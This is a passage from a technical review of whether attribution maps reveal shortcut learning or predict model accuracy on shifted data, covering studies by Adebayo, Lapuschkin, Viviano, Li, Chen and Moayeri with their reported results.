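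Attribution maps may look normal on unfamiliar images. Adebayo and colleagues, who devised the randomisation checks, found in 2020 that maps distribute importance in much the same way on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones, and so cannot be used to detect unfamiliar images. This finding is reported in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022). It need not contradict the results for clothing, because attribution-based confidence runs the model again on masked copies, and the extra information may come from those runs instead of from the map.

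For text, Chrysostomou and Aletras tested whether maps become less faithful when a classifier reads a different kind of document. They trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. They then ran a deletion test of faithfulness by hiding the words with the highest attribution. The score, called comprehensiveness, is the fall in the probability of the predicted class. These are the results for a model trained on Yelp reviews of businesses, with F1 as the measure of accuracy and DeepLift as the attribution method:

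| Test data | F1 | Comprehensiveness, DeepLift | Comprehensiveness, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 96.9 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 86.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Full film reviews | 88.6 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The model was less accurate on film reviews, yet the maps seemed more faithful. DeepLift's lead over random words is 0.04 in all three rows, so the apparent rise in faithfulness came from the model becoming easier to disturb by hiding any words, even random ones.

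The best of the five attribution methods, which multiplies the model's attention weights by their gradients, behaved differently. Its lead over random words was 0.08 on Yelp, 0.07 on the film sentences and 0.15 on the full film reviews. On the full reviews, the maps were more faithful by this measure, but the model was less accurate. A monitor that treated high comprehensiveness as a sign of reliability would have rated the model higher where it made more mistakes.

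These figures are averages over whole datasets. Chrysostomou and Aletras did not test whether comprehensiveness separates right from wrong predictions within one dataset, or whether it does so better than the model's confidence. Their models also choose between two or three fixed labels. When a language model writes free text, an error is often a single unsupported statement in a longer answer, so a detector would have to find that statement as well as score the answer.

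## Do attribution maps reveal how a model will do on shifted data?

Shortcuts fail when the data change, so a map that exposes one can help people predict errors that a test set from the original source would miss. Exposing shortcuts is where maps have had their clearest successes. In the best-known cases, people came to suspect a shortcut by looking at what the maps highlighted, not from a stability or concentration score, and then checked their suspicion in some other way.

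### Shortcuts that maps exposed

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a classifier of everyday photographs. On many pictures of horses, the attribution map highlighted a line of text at the edge of the picture instead of the animal. The text named the photograph's source and appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The researchers confirmed that the classifier relied on this text by editing the pictures. When they removed the text, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture a horse.

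Spectral Relevance Analysis groups similar maps together, so an analyst can inspect a few typical maps from each group instead of looking through thousands. The analyst can then notice an odd strategy that the model uses on only some pictures. Researchers call such strategies the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, studied networks that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Attribution maps highlighted text markers and other areas outside the lungs. The networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The maps suggested why performance fell, but the new X-rays were needed to show that it fell and by how much.

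The effect also occurs in models that learn without labels, which matters because developers build many other systems on top of them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann et al., 2024) found the effect to be widespread, using maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output's score back through the network one layer at a time. One model for detecting defects in factory products relied partly on fine pixel noise. It missed more defects when a smoother image-resizing method removed that noise.

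An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), compared attribution maps with outlines people had drawn around the true anomalies. Every model it tested was sometimes right for the wrong reason, and the wrong reasons differed between models. Combining the models reduced the problem and improved the results.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that work like this could become a kind of model evaluation, because two models with the same scores can reach their answers in very different ways. They require a claim about how a model works to be falsifiable, to hold up when researchers repeat the analysis or change the data, and to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. None of the four families of interpretation methods they rate meets all three standards, and attention maps, the family closest to attribution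 maps, meet none.

The horse classifier's map led to the claim that the classifier relies on the tag. That claim meets the first and third standards because it could have been false and it predicted what would happen to the picture of the car. The map alone did not provide that prediction. Published successes are also weak evidence of how often people examine maps and miss a shortcut, or suspect one that isn't there. Measuring these errors requires networks whose shortcuts the researchers already know.

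### Can users find a shortcut they do not suspect?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. Each shortcut was a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and appeared in only one class. To check whether a network had learned a shortcut, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these pictures moved to the shortcut's class, and as normal if every shortcut moved fewer than 10%.

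They then compared maps by structural similarity (SSIM). The ideal map for a network that relies on the tag would mark the tag and nothing else. These are some of the results for the tag:

| Data | Attribution method | Shortcut network against ideal map | Normal network against ideal map | The two networks on untagged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
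| | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The first column of scores shows that the maps did mark the tag when the network relied on it. But the second column shows that they also marked it when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps matched the ideal map for a tag-reading network better than the tag-reading network's own maps did. A user who saw the tag light up would learn almost nothing about whether the network relied on it. (Some of this similarity may come from the large dark areas that both maps share, since the ideal map is empty except for the tag.)

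The last column simulates a user who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. On their scale, however, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did look different under three of the four methods. This difference would be a warning only if it were larger than the difference between the maps of two normal networks trained separately, and the measure doesn't include that comparison.

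*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) supports this more hopeful reading. It found that explanations often contain substantial information about a network's reliance on a shortcut, but in a form people usually can't see. A numerical score might therefore detect reliance that a person looking at the maps would miss. The evaluator would still need examples of maps from networks without the shortcut, and nobody has shown that stability or concentration is the right score.

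The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes, even for someone looking for it. An attribution map shows which parts of an image a network is sensitive to, and a blur has no distinct object to highlight.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants were warned that there might be a shortcut. For the classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among people who also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned. The maps seem to have made people a little more cautious, but a median of 3 is not a rejection. The median was 2 only among people who were warned and saw a different kind of explanation, which measures how much a network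 uses a named concept.

### Moving the map to the right place

If misplaced attribution causes poor results on shifted data, training a network to keep its attribution in the right place should improve those results. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, using one artificial task and two medical ones, with ten training runs for each method.

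In the artificial task, the network had to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two. During training, the position of a small box in a bottom corner indicated the correct answer, and the test reversed its position. In the first medical task, the network looked for enlarged hearts on X-rays from two sources. During training, 90% of the sick patients came from one source, and in the test 90% came from the other. In the second medical task, the network looked for pneumonia, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken took the place of the source.

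Each picture had a mask showing where the relevant information was. For the crosses and the pneumonia, the masks followed the crosses or boxes that experts had drawn. For the heart task, the mask was just a circle that left out the edges of the picture. Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training with five methods that use the masks:

- Shuffled training scrambles all pixels outside the mask.
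- ActDiff trains the network to represent a picture in the same way whether or not those pixels are scrambled.
- The adversarial method has the same aim, but uses a second network that tries to tell scrambled from intact pictures by their representations.
- GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalise gradients outside the mask.

They scored each map by taking its top pixels, as many as the mask contained, and computing the Jaccard overlap between those pixels and the mask. They measured performance on the shifted test data by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

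On the artificial task, map quality and test results rose together. Ordinary training produced an AUC near zero because the network followed the box, and all the methods that moved attribution away from the box did better. The medical results, with Integrated Gradients as the attribution method, were less orderly:

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
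| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. On the heart task, shuffled training had the best AUC, although its maps matched the masks much less closely than ActDiff's. When the researchers removed the link between disease and source from the heart data, GradMask still improved the overlap from 0.42 to 0.48, but the AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94.

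Viviano and colleagues plot the results for each network but give no correlation coefficients. Across the six rows of the table, the correlation between AUC and overlap is 0.49 for hearts and −0.12 for pneumonia. With maps made by covering parts of the image, the correlations are 0.19 and −0.70. Six points are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.49 runs from about −0.53 to 0.93.

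The pneumonia maps may also have been too poor to test the idea. If a mask covers a share q of the picture, a map with its top pixels in random places has an overlap of about

$$\frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

A mask covering a tenth of the picture would give 0.05, the same as ordinary training. No method moved the Integrated Gradients maps far into the boxes, so the experiment doesn't show how a network with well-placed maps would have done. It does show that a network can improve greatly on shifted data without its map improving.

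The improvement also depended on having shifted data during development. Viviano and colleagues tuned each method on validation data in which the link between disease and source, or view, was the reverse of that in the training data. When the validation data had the same link as the training data, every method stayed below chance on the pneumonia test, even those that used the masks.

This evidence concerns where the attribution falls. Viviano and colleagues did not measure stability or concentration, and a map can be stable and concentrated in the wrong place. Their results still count against the assumption that a better map reflects a better model, which is the usual reason for trusting stability and concentration scores.

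### Training for consistent maps

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, trained for a property closer to stability. They wanted a network's map of an animal to stay much the same when the animal appears in a different place. No photograph has an exact counterpart from another location, so their method blends two pictures x and x′ that have the same label but come from different sources:

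$$\tilde{x} = \tau x + (1-\tau)x'$$

It then penalises the distance between the blended image's map, e(x̃), and the same blend of the two original images' maps, τe(x) + (1 − τ)e(x′). A second penalty, on the sum of the absolute attributions, stops the network from reducing the first by spreading attribution evenly over the image.

Their main test used Terra Incognita, about 11,000 wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras at four locations. They trained on three locations and tested on the fourth, then averaged the results over the four choices of test location. The inconsistency score in the table is the first penalty, rescaled so that ordinary training scores 1. The insertion score measures faithfulness. It is higher when adding the top pixels to a blurred picture quickly restores the prediction.

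| Training | Inconsistency | Insertion score | Accuracy at new location (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.584 | 46.1 |
| GroupDRO | 0.992 | 0.597 | 43.2 |
| IRM | 0.967 | 0.520 | 47.6 |
| Mixup | 0.982 | 0.486 | 47.9 |
| CGC | 0.387 | 0.298 | 47.8 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.221 | 0.644 | 53.0 |

Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 53.0% on a benchmark where the other methods gained less than two points. The method also raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.5% on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, and cut error by 18.5% in a model that predicts urban growth.

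CGC, which also trains the network's maps, produced far more consistent maps than Mixup, which only blends training examples, but the two were equally accurate at new locations. The correlation between inconsistency and accuracy is −0.76 across all six methods, but −0.38 without Li and colleagues' own method. GroupDRO had the second-highest insertion score and the lowest accuracy. Li and colleagues took the accuracies of the first four methods from an earlier benchmark, so those figures may describe different networks from the ones whose maps they scored.

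They also tried each penalty on its own, with one of the VLCS collections as the test set:

| Training | Inconsistency | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.000 | 74.6 |
| Consistency penalty only | 0.909 | 78.1 |
| Size penalty only | 0.364 | 71.2 |
| Both | 0.773 | 80.2 |

The network whose maps looked most consistent was the least accurate. The size penalty may have made the maps look consistent just by shrinking all the attributions.

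These figures may be wrong, however, because Li and colleagues' main results give the full method an inconsistency of 0.229 on the same test set, not 0.773. Since 1 − 0.773 is 0.227, the last three rows may list reductions in inconsistency rather than inconsistency itself. If so, the consistency penalty produced the most consistent maps, as expected, and both networks trained with it were more accurate than the two trained without it. The experiment would support the method, though it would still concern networks trained on the measure.

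### Adding adversarial training

In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine a similar penalty with adversarial training. Their method, EGAT, penalises changes in the predictions and the Grad-CAM map when PGD alters the image. It also trains the network to classify blended images and pulls each map towards a guide showing where attribution should be.

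They support it with a theorem about two pictures that show the same object against different backgrounds. If d is the distance between the backgrounds, and the gradient map changes by at most κ times any change in the input, then

$$|f(x_{\text{new}}) - f(x)| \le \|\nabla_{\text{bg}} f(x)\|\, d + \frac{\kappa}{2}\, d^2$$

where ∇_bg f is the part of the gradient map that lies on the background. So a network should cope with a new background if its map gives the old one little weight and is stable. This is a direct argument that stability should help under distribution shift, but the guarantee is useful only when d is small. Suppose half of the 150,528 values in a photograph belong to the background and each changes by 0.3. Then d² is about 6,800, and κ would have to be below 0.00003 to keep the second term under 0.1. The theorem also concerns gradient maps, while EGAT trains Grad-CAM maps.

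To test EGAT on shifted data, Chen and colleagues trained on each of the four VLCS collections and tested on the other three, for 12 combinations in total. EGAT beat ordinary training in 11 of them and averaged 65.9% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for ordinary training. A simpler method that only penalises large input gradients, with no guide or consistency term, averaged 63.6%, which is about half of EGAT's gain over ordinary training.

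The comparison with two of the other methods, including Li and colleagues', is unreliable because several of their accuracies are identical to two decimal places when the training and test collections are swapped. For example, Li and colleagues' method scores 34.75% when trained on Caltech101 and tested on SUN09, and also 34.75% in the reverse direction, where EGAT and three other methods score between 67% and 74%. Some of these numbers are probably copying errors.

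Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why EGAT sometimes loses to other methods. First, attribution maps are noisy in cluttered scenes, and training on a noisy map can strengthen a shortcut. Second, when the features that really define a class differ between datasets, training for a stable map can tie the network to features that do not transfer, so greater stability would be a disadvantage.

The guide is also crude. To avoid the cost of human labels, EGAT uses a greyscale copy of the picture, so a white wall behind a black dog gets a higher target than the dog. Replacing these guides with human-drawn ones raised accuracy on two of the unfamiliar collections from 39.0% to 45.4% and from 46.6% to 56.8%. Human knowledge of the object's location clearly helped, but it does not come from the network's own map.

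Neither Li and colleagues' gain nor EGAT's shows that consistent maps predict reliability in networks trained in other ways. A penalty may change more than the consistency of a network's maps. Accuracy could rise because the network also has smaller gradients or, with EGAT, because it has learned from blended pictures. Chen and colleagues tested EGAT without some of its parts, but not on shifted data, so we don't know which part caused the gain there.

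In networks trained without the penalty, consistency may vary for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as the scale of the attributions. An evaluator who receives a finished network needs to know whether the score separates good networks from bad ones when they weren't trained to improve it. The comparison of CGC with Mixup suggests that networks can differ greatly in consistency without differing in accuracy.

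### Faithfulness outside the training domain

A map could also warn of distribution shift by becoming less faithful. But as an earlier example with reviews showed, a text classifier's maps can seem more faithful on unfamiliar text because hiding any words changes the model's output more. Chrysostomou and Aletras report other such cases in their full results. They trained six classifiers on different kinds of reviews and tested each on its own kind and on two others, giving 12 comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar text.

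Accuracy, measured by F1, fell in all 12 comparisons. For Integrated Gradients, comprehensiveness (the fall in the predicted class's probability when the top-ranked words are hidden) rose in eight comparisons and fell in three. When randomly chosen words were hidden instead, it rose in ten. Random words matched or beat several attribution methods in some cases, so Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend reporting the random result beside every faithfulness score.

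Subtracting the random result gives a fairer measure, but it doesn't track accuracy either. Integrated Gradients' lead over random words fell in six comparisons, rose in three and stayed the same in three. The two largest falls, of 0.03 each, came in the two comparisons where F1 dropped least, by 0.1 and 2.2 points. When a classifier trained on pantry product reviews was tested on digital music reviews, F1 dropped by 10.7 points and the lead did not change. These are small differences between rounded averages, so a weak relationship is still possible, but an evaluator could not have used them to guess where the classifiers would do badly.

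### Robust networks and their backgrounds

Adversarial training tends to make gradient maps look cleaner. If it also made networks rely more on shortcuts, networks with cleaner maps could do worse on shifted data. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, give a theoretical reason to expect this greater reliance on shortcuts and test for it in 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks.

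The theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number from several features. The "core" features determine the number, and the others only correlate with it in the training data. Training against Euclidean attacks favours models that spread their weight over several features, as with the linear classifiers discussed earlier.

Suppose a core feature and a shortcut feature always have equal values in the training data. Adversarial training with a Euclidean limit on the perturbation then favours a model that uses both features over one that uses only the core feature. If the limit is instead ε on each feature separately, the attacker can move both models' outputs equally far, so using the shortcut brings no advantage.

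That changes if the shortcut feature has larger values. If it is always three times the core feature, a weight of 1/3 on the shortcut alone gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature, but the attacker can move the output by only ε/3 instead of ε. Adversarial training could therefore make a network rely more on such a shortcut, for example a large, high-contrast hospital mark on an X-ray.

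The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Moayeri and colleagues placed objects on new backgrounds and measured how much accuracy fell when the backgrounds came from random pictures instead of pictures of the same class. Accuracy fell more than it did for an ordinary network in nine of the ten networks trained against Euclidean attacks, and in five of the ten trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. For a ResNet-50 with the strongest Euclidean training, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its initial value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version. They also tested land birds and water birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, and accuracy dropped more than in ordinary networks for all ten Euclidean networks and six of the per-pixel networks.

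Adversarially trained networks are less accurate even on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so Moayeri and colleagues also divided each network's accuracy on shifted data by its accuracy on those pictures. This ratio was about the same for all networks on pictures with added noise or blur, which leave the background in place. It was lower for the adversarially trained networks on household objects photographed in unusual places and positions. Adversarial training seems to do harm when the usual link between object and background breaks. But in some wider networks, adversarial training with a limit on how much each pixel can change reduced reliance on backgrounds, which the theory does not explain.

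A shortcut can raise adversarial accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures slightly red or green according to their class and trained networks on them normally. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. An evaluator using only adversarial accuracy would have preferred the networks with the strongest shortcut. A second measure would be valuable here, but an attribution map may have no particular region to mark, because the tint covers the whole picture.

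Moayeri and colleagues did not score the networks' maps, so the link between clean maps and reliance on backgrounds is indirect. The link is also weaker for how concentrated the maps are than for how they look. Training against Euclidean attacks increased reliance on backgrounds most consistently, but Lunk and colleagues found that it does not concentrate gradient maps. Training against attacks that limit the change to each pixel does concentrate them, but its effect on reliance on backgrounds was mixed. The 20 networks are public, so a researcher could measure the stability and concentration of their maps and test whether either predicts the loss of accuracy on new backgrounds once adversarial accuracy is known.
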